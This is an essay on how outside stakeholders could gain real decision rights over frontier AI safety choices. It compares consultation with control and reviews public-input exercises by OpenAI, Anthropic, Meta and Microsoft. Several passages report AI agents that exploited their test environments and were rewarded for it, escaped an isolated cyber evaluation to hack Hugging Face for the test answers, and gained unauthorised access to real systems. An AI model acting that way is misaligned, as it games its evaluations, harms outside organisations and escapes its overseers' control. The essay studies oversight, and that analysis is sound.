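# How outside stakeholders can share control over frontier AI safety decisions

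## Which safety decisions are at stake, and who makes them now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop these models and judge whether they are safe enough to train, use and sell. In 2026, a scientific panel set up under the United Nations noted that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own technology, according to UN India's *AI explained*.

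A safety decision is a choice about risk, such as whether to start a training run, release a model or pause. An outside stakeholder is a person or organization that the developer does not control and that is affected by its safety decisions or has some role in checking them. Whether outsiders can share in a decision depends a good deal on where in the company it is made and who makes it.

Much of what the public knows about these decisions comes from safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards developers will require at each level of dangerous capability. A newer tool is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI in September 2026 calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceding that it would struggle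 to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced them.

### The decisions, in the order they arise

1. Setting risk thresholds. Someone has to settle how much harm counts and what a model must be able to do before special rules apply. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company then defines two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, the bar is far lower: the risks in scope include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

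2. Starting a large training run. A run commits money and computing power to a model whose abilities nobody yet knows for certain. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, as it explained in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

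3. Using a model internally. Employees put a model to practical work before the public sees it. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) with a safety review before a model moves to the next.

4. Choosing safeguards. These cost money. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors. Competition also enters here: under its 2025 framework the company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

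5. Releasing. The company decides whether to accept whatever risk remains once the safeguards are in place, and on what terms customers get the model.

6. Responding to an incident. Staff decide how serious an event is, whether to stop the work that caused it, and whether the law obliges the company to report it.

7. Pausing. A pause can come at any of the earlier points. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

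Public debate tends to focus on model releases because outsiders can see them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on institutional control over AI, describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time a release is considered, the company has paid for the training, its staff may already rely on the model, and the evidence comes from tests chosen earlier. A reviewer who arrives at that point can still refuse, but many people will already have partly agreed to the release.

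According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found in its own records that during one training run, its agents (models that carry out long series of steps on their own) increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Such rewards can strengthen the habit. A test of the finished model might catch the behaviour, but the choices that contributed to it are made much earlier.

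### Who decides at OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework describes how the company makes deployment decisions. Before a deployment, the results of capability tests go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

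The middle link holds most of the power. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can also decide without the group, which in the framework's wording "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". When someone proposes a change to the framework itself, the proposal travels the same route, so the person who applies a threshold can also approve moving it. (Material changes to the newer governance framework do go before the board committee for oversight, and OpenAI promises to publish the reasons within 30 days.)

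The board committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which says the committee is responsible for safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, interprets this as giving the committee, in effect, the right to halt releases.

Outsiders take part in these decisions by invitation. OpenAI commits to working with third-party testers if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The advisory group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinion, and the 2026 governance framework also makes this optional.

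An episode in August 2026 showed how much discretion the rules leave OpenAI. Under its 2025 framework, the company should halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached that level. It drew up stricter security and monitoring requirements, let the Astra work that met them continue, and kept a significant number of other workloads paused. OpenAI therefore both made the finding and wrote the standard it then had to meet. Its response may well have been sensible, and by its own account was expensive.

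OpenAI said the same month that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's November post names the same bodies but uses looser terms, stating that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. This wording doesn't specify which decisions the advisory group actually sees.

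Decision chains at other companies are harder to follow. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The researchers often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail something close to a dedicated executive risk officer. Three others (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mentioned a related role, and Google DeepMind is not among them. The scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025, so a company with good safety practices but a vague document would score poorly.

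### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to fetch the answers to the test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. Axios reported from the company's later technical report that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission around the end of May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff looked into the alert and let the evaluation run. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials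 and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check before release would not have covered it. Whoever was on call made the decision that mattered on 27 June, without any outsider taking part. It is unclear whether an outsider would have read the alert any better, and OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Other developers then reported incidents of their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta also said that its models had hacked real-world systems during testing. On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, gained limited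 access to the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. In these later cases, the public depended on the developer to look for the problem and disclose it.

### Outsiders, their stakes and their means

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. This is roughly true of independent evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research, which test models and study incidents. Their main assets are expertise and a reputation for candour, and they depend on the developer for access. When OpenAI asked the two to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, it limited the request to 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. That week includes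 many of the key events, but not the earlier sightings or the alert of 27 June, for which the public has OpenAI's own account. In September OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to let evaluators work inside the companies, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the developers keep considerable control over what these evaluators see and publish.

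Governments are responsible for public safety and are the only outsiders with the force of law behind them. After the July break-in, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the industry. These powers let governments investigate what has already happened. A government's authority also ends at its borders, while the companies compete worldwide.

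The affected publics have the largest stake in these decisions and the weakest means of influencing them. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026), where the UN Secretary-General warned that governments and people will have less say the further AI advances without shared rules. People can also be affected without using AI themselves. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but agents still ran code on 41 of its production servers. Someone harmed in this way can complain, sue or go to the press, but only after the harm has happened.

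Large customers can do a little more. Stelling and colleagues observe that a business that builds a product on a frontier model takes on operational and legal risk from decisions it did not make. Such a business can ask for assurances in its contract or move to another supplier, while an individual subscriber can only cancel.

Employees work under the developer's direction, but they count as outside stakeholders when they speak as a group that management does not control, for example in an open letter. They also know more than anyone else on this list. At OpenAI, any employee may report a suspected breach of the framework and may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. An employee acting alone has fewer options. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the laboratories of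 "gambling with our lives". He got a wide hearing but gave up his position inside the company.

Investors have influence over every company because training runs need capital. A catastrophe would cost them dearly, but so would a long delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that concern about delay usually prevails, and that investors more often price in speed than risk. They cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. Commitments on that scale give investors good reason to ask about safety, but also a strong interest in hearing that the next release can go ahead.

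## What separates real influence from consultation?

Investors, customers, evaluators and governments each have some influence on a frontier AI company, but it is hard to say how much without a way to compare them. Consultation makes this harder because it can look a lot like sharing a decision, even though the company remains free to ignore the views it asks for. The best-known attempt to distinguish the two comes from American city planning in the 1960s.

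### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted public participation into eight levels by how much power citizens had over the result. She had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and took many of her examples from it.

The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. Arnstein did not count either as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. Citizens receive information, give opinions or even get a few seats on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs give citizens power. In a partnership, citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions. With delegated power, citizens have the dominant say over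 a particular programme, and under citizen control they run it.

Sherry Arnstein argued that participation is another term for citizen power, and that without a transfer of power it lets officials say they considered every side while only some sides benefit. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, residents demanded to know why they had played no part in drafting the city's Model Cities proposal. Officials held a "vote" on each component, asking for a show of hands for and against a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

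Residents in Philadelphia did better. They threatened to protest against their city's application unless they got time to review it, then rewrote the section on their own role, and the city accepted their version word for word. They received five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month to pay for their own planners and organisers. The city agency could not send a plan to the council until it had settled any disagreement with them, though the elected council kept a final veto. Arnstein classed this arrangement as partnership. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one of those it took angry demands from residents.

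Arnstein knew the ladder simplified things. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. She also took seriously the objections to citizen control, including that it could cost more, be less efficient and let opportunists take advantage.

The political scientist Archon Fung raises a more basic objection in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006). He argues that the ladder confuses how much influence people have with how much they ought to have. Consultation is the better role for some problems, even though the ladder presents each step up as an improvement. Fung borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who said that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches. If that is the knowledge a decision lacks, the wearer only has to complain. *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* (Tritter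 and McCallum, 2006) makes a related point about health services, where a ladder based only on power leaves out the different knowledge that patients and professionals have.

One of Arnstein's own cases supports Fung. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed lessons in consumer spending because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that these shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, often when nowhere else nearby would. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation changed the plan because the planners wanted to know what they had missed.

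I think Fung is right about what is desirable, but the ladder is still useful as a description. His own scale also ranks participation by how much authority people have, without assuming that more is better. At the lowest level, people take part for their own education or out of civic duty. At higher levels, they may sway public opinion, advise officials or govern jointly with them. At the top, they make the decisions directly.

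AI projects have mostly stayed in the lower half of that range. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* reports on a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation. It is an academic's guest post for the OECD and does not represent the organisation's views. The academic asks policymakers to distinguish consultative engagement, which informs someone else's decision, from governance authority, which is binding.

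### Open process and open decision

Companies and their critics often confuse an open process, a published decision, and an open decision. In an open process, outsiders can see how a company reaches a decision, or take part in the discussion. When a company publishes a decision, outsiders learn the result and perhaps the reasons. A decision is open only if outsiders can change it.

Nonbinding advice has some force when it is published. In Sweden, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, a council of senior judges called Lagrådet says publicly whether a proposed law is legally sound before parliament votes on it. The council cannot stop the bill, but a government that goes ahead against its advice has to do so openly, which makes the advice harder to ignore. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasons for material changes to its governance framework is weaker, because no outside body has to give a public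 opinion first.

Process and decision can be open or closed independently of each other, which gives four combinations:

| | Closed decision (outsiders cannot change it) | Open decision (outsiders can change it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Open process** | Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct for its models: in September 2026 the company invited public comment for six weeks, but it decides what to adopt. | Philadelphia's Model Cities plan: residents could attend the planning meetings, and the city agency had to settle disagreements with them before it submitted a plan. |
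| **Closed process** | OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026: the company made the finding, wrote the safeguards and then announced what it had done. | Bank supervision: a supervisor examines a bank largely in confidence, and can block a dividend or freeze a product. |

The bank example belongs under "open" because the supervisor is an outsider that can make the bank do something its managers have decided against. This is true even though the supervisor's questions and warnings mostly stay between it and the bank. People who comment on Microsoft's draft don't have that power, however many comments the company publishes.

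When supervision is secret, other outsiders cannot tell a careful supervisor from a timid one until something goes wrong. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. But it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

It also matters who the outsider is. If a regulator can block a model's release, the people the model may harm still have no influence over the decision unless they have some way to influence the regulator.

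### From notice to removal

A decision right is a defined power over a decision. Imagine that a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. An outside reviewer believes that the model would help criminals break into hospital computers, and the developer considers the risk acceptable. What happens next depends on which right the reviewer holds. From weakest to strongest:

1. Notice. The developer has to tell the reviewer about the release beforehand. It does so, and releases the model on 1 June. The reviewer has gained a few weeks in which to warn hospitals or a regulator, which helps only if one of them can act.

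2. Comment. The reviewer can put its objection to the people who will decide. They read it, disagree and release the model. If the developer also has to reply in writing, there is at least a record for anyone who later asks why it went ahead.

3. Access. The reviewer can test the model and read the developer's own results. Suppose it finds that the model can break into seven out of ten mock hospital networks. The objection is now much harder to dismiss and may change the developer's mind. If it doesn't, the release goes ahead, and a reviewer with no right to publish has to keep the finding to itself.

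4. Publication. The reviewer can publish its results without the developer's permission. The developer can still release the model, but hospitals, insurers, journalists and legislators now know about the risk. Their reaction determines how much this costs the developer.

5. Delay. The reviewer can hold the release for 30 days. If nobody gives way, the model comes out on 1 July. Hospitals have had a month to repair weaknesses and a regulator has had a month to step in. The developer may also decide that it would rather add a safeguard than lose the month.

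6. Veto. The model stays unreleased unless the reviewer agrees or someone overrules the reviewer on appeal. The developer can add safeguards, appeal or give up. If the veto covers only public release, it can also go on using the model internally.

7. Appointment and removal. The outsider chooses the people who decide and can dismiss them. If the chief executive insists on 1 June, the outsider can install someone else. This right reaches decisions that a reviewer might never hear about, such as which training runs to start. It is a clumsy way to settle a single release, though, because the replacement may take the same view and the model may already be out.

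The developer remains free to release the model on 1 June if outside stakeholders have only rights to notice, comment, access and publication. Powers of delay, veto or removal limit that freedom. A power to delay or veto is a form of stop authority, the power to halt a defined action whether or not the company agrees.

The ranking is rough, since a damning report from a respected reviewer might have more effect than a 30-day delay, especially if large customers read it. The rights also depend on one another, because a reviewer who can veto a model but not test it has to guess whether it is safe. Funding matters too. Arnstein thought partnerships worked best when residents could pay their leaders and hire their own technicians and lawyers. The same is probably true of AI, where testing a model properly takes specialist staff and a lot of computing power.

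### A rough measure of influence

A list of rights does not show how much difference an outsider makes in practice. One way to think about it is to compare two chances. This is an illustration, not an established test:

Influence = P(release | no objection) − P(release | objection)

One way to measure an outsider's influence is to compare the chance that the developer releases a model if the outsider does not object with the chance that it releases the same model if the outsider does. The idea has a long history in political science. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl defined power as a relation between people, expressed it in symbols and suggested using it to rank US senators by their power over legislation. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* spells out the two probabilities as the chance that one person does something if another acts and the chance that they do it if the other does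 not.

Suppose the model in the imagined release has a 90% chance of coming out on 1 June if the reviewer stays silent. With only a right to comment, the reviewer might lower this to 85% by objecting, which is an influence of 5 percentage points. With access and a right to publish, the reviewer might lower it to 60%, an influence of 30 points. If the reviewer has a veto and uses it, the model can come out on time only if a quick appeal succeeds. If the chance of that is 5%, the reviewer's influence is 85 points.

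A reviewer's measured influence depends on the outcome chosen. A 30-day delay cuts the chance of release on 1 June from 90% to zero, a difference of 90 percentage points. But it might cut the chance of release by the end of the year only from 95% to 93%, a difference of 2 points. How much influence the reviewer has therefore depends on whether a month matters, and it might matter a great deal to hospitals with weaknesses to repair.

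A more serious difficulty is that the reviewer either objects to a given model or doesn't, so nobody observes what would have happened in the other case. Comparing models that drew an objection with models that didn't can be a badly misleading substitute.

A gap in release rates can overstate a reviewer's influence. Suppose a reviewer looks at 100 proposed releases and objects to the 20 most dangerous models, which the developer's own staff also had doubts about. The developer releases 76 of the 80 models that drew no objection (95%) and 8 of the 20 that did (40%), a gap of 55 percentage points. If the developer would have released 10 of those 20 (50%) without the objections, then the objections stopped two releases, and the reviewer's influence on these models is 10 points. The other 45 points arise because those models were riskier. If the developer would have released only 8 without the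 objections, the reviewer had no influence, and the gap would still be 55 points.

The same mistake is easy to make with a single event. If an outside reviewer had objected a few days before OpenAI's two-week training pause, the objection would have appeared to cause the pause.

A developer could reduce the problem by writing down its provisional decision before it hears from the reviewer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to make a similar record before they act, showing who challenged the decision and what came of it. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. Companies could game this figure too, since a developer that privately expects to release in July can write down 1 June as its release date, hear the objection and appear to concede a month's delay.

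Counting a reviewer's objections can miss its influence. Suppose a reviewer with a veto approves ten releases out of ten. The veto may have had no effect, or the developer may have dropped two other models, or spent months on safeguards, because it expected the reviewer to say no. Bank supervisors rely on this kind of anticipation. They seldom use their strongest powers, because a warning is often enough when the bank knows that an order could follow.

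Influence over the agenda is even harder to see. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted play areas for small children. Most of them didn't know what else was available, and she suggests that play areas might have ranked lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. The mothers answered honestly, but whoever wrote the questions had already made the most important decision, which was what options to tell them about.

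Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that AI companies tend to consult people late and on discrete parts of a product. The company chooses the questions and can leave out those that would most disrupt its business. For example, a developer could ask a thousand people how its model should refuse a dangerous request without asking them whether to build the model.

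Outsiders can also set the agenda. A standards body that defines what counts as a dangerous cyber capability, or an evaluator that designs the test a developer adopts, shapes the release decision months before anyone could object to it. The formula would leave out both kinds of influence, though either may matter more than a right to comment on 31 May.

### Control and contestability

People who agree that consultation is not enough still disagree about what to ask for instead. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for control, which they define as requiring identifiable people or institutions that can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action while that can still alter the outcome. These people or institutions must also be accountable if they fail to act when they should.

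Each part of the definition excludes some kind of oversight. An evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show may never detect the problem. A reviewer who can publish criticism but cannot halt a release does not control it. A court that rules two years after the release acts too late. A supervisor who can approve anything without having to explain the decision is not accountable.

The paper also distinguishes technical control, meaning that someone can monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, meaning that someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates why both matter. OpenAI could have stopped the agents when the early warning signs appeared, but nobody there realised they should.

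Companies can easily claim to have such arrangements, so the paper sets four tests for an answer. It must name a person as the owner, not a committee or a job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect or will take effect. It must include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it must identify a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop can still pass if it says so plainly.

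The statement "We work closely with independent experts" fails all four tests. By contrast, suppose a company names the outsider who has been able to halt its releases since 1 March. It reports that she has reviewed twelve releases and that three changed after she objected, and it admits that she has stopped none. It adds that it rehearsed a stop in May in front of an observer. A reader can check all of these claims.

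These tests are useful, but a company could pass them with a stop so narrow that it would never apply to anything important. The paper warns against lists of triggers designed never to apply. It also discloses that three of its authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in demand for it. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the auditing of company accounts, but presents them as analogies, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

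Cohen and Suzor argue in *Internet Policy Review* that although AI companies say they serve the public interest, people disagree about what it requires, and their views change as new uses and harms appear. No company, citizens' assembly or regulator can settle the question permanently, so Cohen and Suzor call for contestability, meaning that members of the public should be able to join together to challenge decisions, and the people in charge should have good reason to respond.

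Real influence, as opposed to consultation, depends on three conditions. People need ways to organise, because few individuals have the time or money to take on a large company. Power needs to be divided among several bodies, so that there is more than one place to apply pressure. And the public needs information that does not come only from the company.

All this amounts to a right to challenge, which is weaker than a veto. Cohen and Suzor are wary of vetoes and powers of removal because a body that can overrule another has no formal incentive to explain itself. Their example is OpenAI in late 2023, when the nonprofit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board held the strongest right on the scale, but it did not give clear and persuasive reasons, which made its decision hard to defend. After staff threatened to resign and investors applied pressure, Altman returned and most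 of the board's members left.

They would prefer many bodies that check one another, each independent enough to do its job but still open to scrutiny by the others. In one of their examples, a production manager at a drug company needs the chief executive's approval to overrule adverse findings from quality control. The executive can still approve, but by then three people have had to discuss the matter and one of them has signed for the decision.

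Contestation can work without a veto. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients. Complaints, a social media campaign, a whistle-blower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and several parliamentary inquiries all helped to expose its errors and illegality before a Royal Commission reported in 2023. None of them could have done so as thoroughly alone. But people had already received unlawful demands by then, and this delay is the main weakness of contestation. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that in some jurisdictions a claimant must show a concrete injury, which makes it hard to sue before harm occurs. Many of their examples also concern AI-generated content and moderation, where a company can usually correct a bad decision later.

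Challenging a frontier safety decision after it is made is sometimes too late. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can copy them, and even a successful challenge won't get the copies back. For a release like this, Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that someone must be able to stop it beforehand.

Cohen and Suzor are right that a veto is not enough. The person who holds it can be mistaken, timid or too close to the company, and the people affected need a way to find out and object. A veto also doesn't settle what the rules should be. OpenAI's two frameworks, for example, set very different thresholds for harm, and no reviewer has special standing to say which is right. These thresholds apply for years and the company can revise them, so there is time for a proper public argument.

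The two positions are also closer than they look. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop certain actions, but with time limits, a fast right of appeal and a published reason whenever someone overrides a stop. Cohen and Suzor accept that the right amount of contestation varies between systems. In the imagined release, a reviewer following both approaches might hold the model for 30 days and publish its reasons immediately. The developer could then appeal, the hospitals could give evidence, and a separate panel would have to rule before 1 July.

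## What have the companies' public consultations changed?

Consulting the public has become normal practice for AI companies. An academic claims in a guest post for the OECD that every major AI laboratory now does it in some form. Participants in the exercises below could not delay or block anything, so their influence depended on what the company had promised and what it chose to do with their answers.

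### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 applicants applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI supplied the list of policy questions that applicants could work on and chose ten teams, which found their own participants. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only model behaviour, although OpenAI accepted that other matters, such as economic impact, could also benefit from democratic oversight. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not yet intend the results to bind its decisions.

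The teams mostly tested methods. One, called Collective Dialogues, asked people to work out policies for AI together. Rappler, a Philippine news outlet that ran another of the ten projects, reported that 85% of the Collective Dialogues participants supported a clause saying that a policy should be expanded and updated as new issues arise. Few people, and probably no company, would object to that. A more interesting result was that participants became more likely to think the public capable of helping to guide AI.

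By February 2025, OpenAI was running its own pilot studies, in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and concluded that people largely agreed with it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, puts agreement at 80% and says that participants came originally from more than 50 countries.

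OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside because of principle or feasibility, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. LLMBase reports that some of the changes were to the guidelines on political content. OpenAI also released the survey data, so outsiders can check what participants said.

This is the clearest case of public input changing an OpenAI policy, but the 80% figure is a poor measure of how much influence people had. If a company writes a document that most people already like, a survey can confirm this without leading to any changes. Participants influence the document through their disagreements with it. Suppose those disagreements produce ten proposals and the company adopts five, two of which it had already planned. The survey then accounts for three changes. If participants cared most about the five rejected proposals,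 even three would overstate their influence.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic used public input to train a model. The company trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023 it ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how groups can govern technology. They asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, what principles an AI model should follow.

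Participants could vote on proposed rules or add their own in Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote and finds statements that the different groups support. By Anthropic's count, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with enough support across the groups, and reworded them as principles suitable for training. The researchers therefore had a good deal of discretion over the final text.

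About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each version. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. On a test for social stereotypes, the model trained on the public version showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, disability and race.

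Members of the public could therefore write rules for training a model without making it less capable, at least at this scale. The bias result is encouraging, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a single test covers only a narrow kind of bias.

The company had not promised to use the public constitution in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, which asks the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This is a small change for so many votes, but it reached a commercial model, and outsiders can trace it to the consultation.

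### Meta's Community Forums

Meta ran its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using deliberative polling. In this method, organisers survey a sample of people, give them briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Comparing the two surveys shows how people's opinions changed after they had thought about the subject.

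At a forum in late 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Another forum, in October 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. Participants considered, for example, whether a chatbot should remember earlier conversations or come across as human. Many were comfortable with human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to an AI.

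Meta treated the results as advice. Outsiders can't easily trace any particular rule for its AI models to a forum, and without a published response to each recommendation, they can't tell whether Meta agreed, disagreed or had already decided. The forums also have less formal power than Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn some of the company's decisions about individual posts.

Cohen and Suzor warn that when a company runs a deliberation designed to reach agreement, the process can hide that some people were left out and can favour those used to formal discussion. A representative sample is also hard to define for a general-purpose model, because new uses keep affecting new groups of people. Meta's 2023 consultation reasonably started with four countries, but they can't represent everyone who uses its products.

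### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of rules for how its own models should behave, and gave anyone six weeks to comment. The company had already spent five to six months on the document, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft had consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public.

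An open call reaches people nobody thought to invite. However, respondents select themselves, so their comments can show which objections exist but not how common they are.

Microsoft asked how to build values into models, whether ideas such as "human flourishing" are concrete enough to test, and how the rules should cover systems in which several AI agents work together. It also asked how AI development could keep advancing while keeping the necessary safety constraints. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, added more personal questions, such as how a model should talk to someone in a sensitive state.

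Microsoft made a clearer promise than the other companies. It said it would publish what it had learned and release a revised code later in the year, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. It expected the revised code to guide its models from 2027, but it did not promise to adopt any suggestion or answer individual objections.

The comment period was due to end around 26 October. By mid-November there was no sign in the press of the revised code or the promised account of the comments. Microsoft may simply have needed more time, since it had given itself until the end of the year.

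The draft states that Microsoft's models are not conscious and rejects the idea that they might deserve welfare or rights. On 1 November, less than a week after the deadline, Suleyman repeated this view on X and expressed surprise at how many people disagreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). He was responding to criticism of an essay he had written, not to comments on the code, and he said new evidence could change his mind. Still, anyone who had used the consultation to argue against this part of the draft would have had little reason to expect a change.

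On 17 November Microsoft announced new coding and cybersecurity models, and it planned to offer the cybersecurity model to a limited group of customers (*Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic*, The Korea Times, 2026). Limiting access may well be a sensible precaution, but who should get a model with such skills is a safety decision on which outsiders might have useful views. The questions reported from the consultation did not cover it.

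### What companies leave off the agenda

All of these exercises were mainly about how a model should behave. No company used them to ask participants whether it should start a particular training run, release a particular model or pause.

Rules about behaviour still matter for safety. Microsoft's draft includes safeguards that would stop its models from helping with chemical or biological weapons and from resisting shutdown. A person who persuades Microsoft to tighten one of these rules has influenced a safety decision. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a rule against resisting shutdown doesn't settle who controls the shutdown mechanism or who decides to use it. The public can therefore help write the rule without having a say in either matter.

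There are two partial exceptions. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI as a partner, asked about 1,000 Americans which risks from AI most needed attention, which is closer to asking what a developer should test for before a release. Microsoft's question about how to advance while keeping safety constraints also touches on the pace of development, but it presupposes that development will continue.

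The wider field of participatory AI looks similar. The OECD guest post describes a review of 80 projects, most of which also kept to narrow details. The post gives no percentage and doesn't explain how the reviewers coded the projects, so readers can't tell how they classified a borderline case such as Anthropic's experiment. The finding is best treated as a rough description of participatory AI in general, not of frontier companies in particular.

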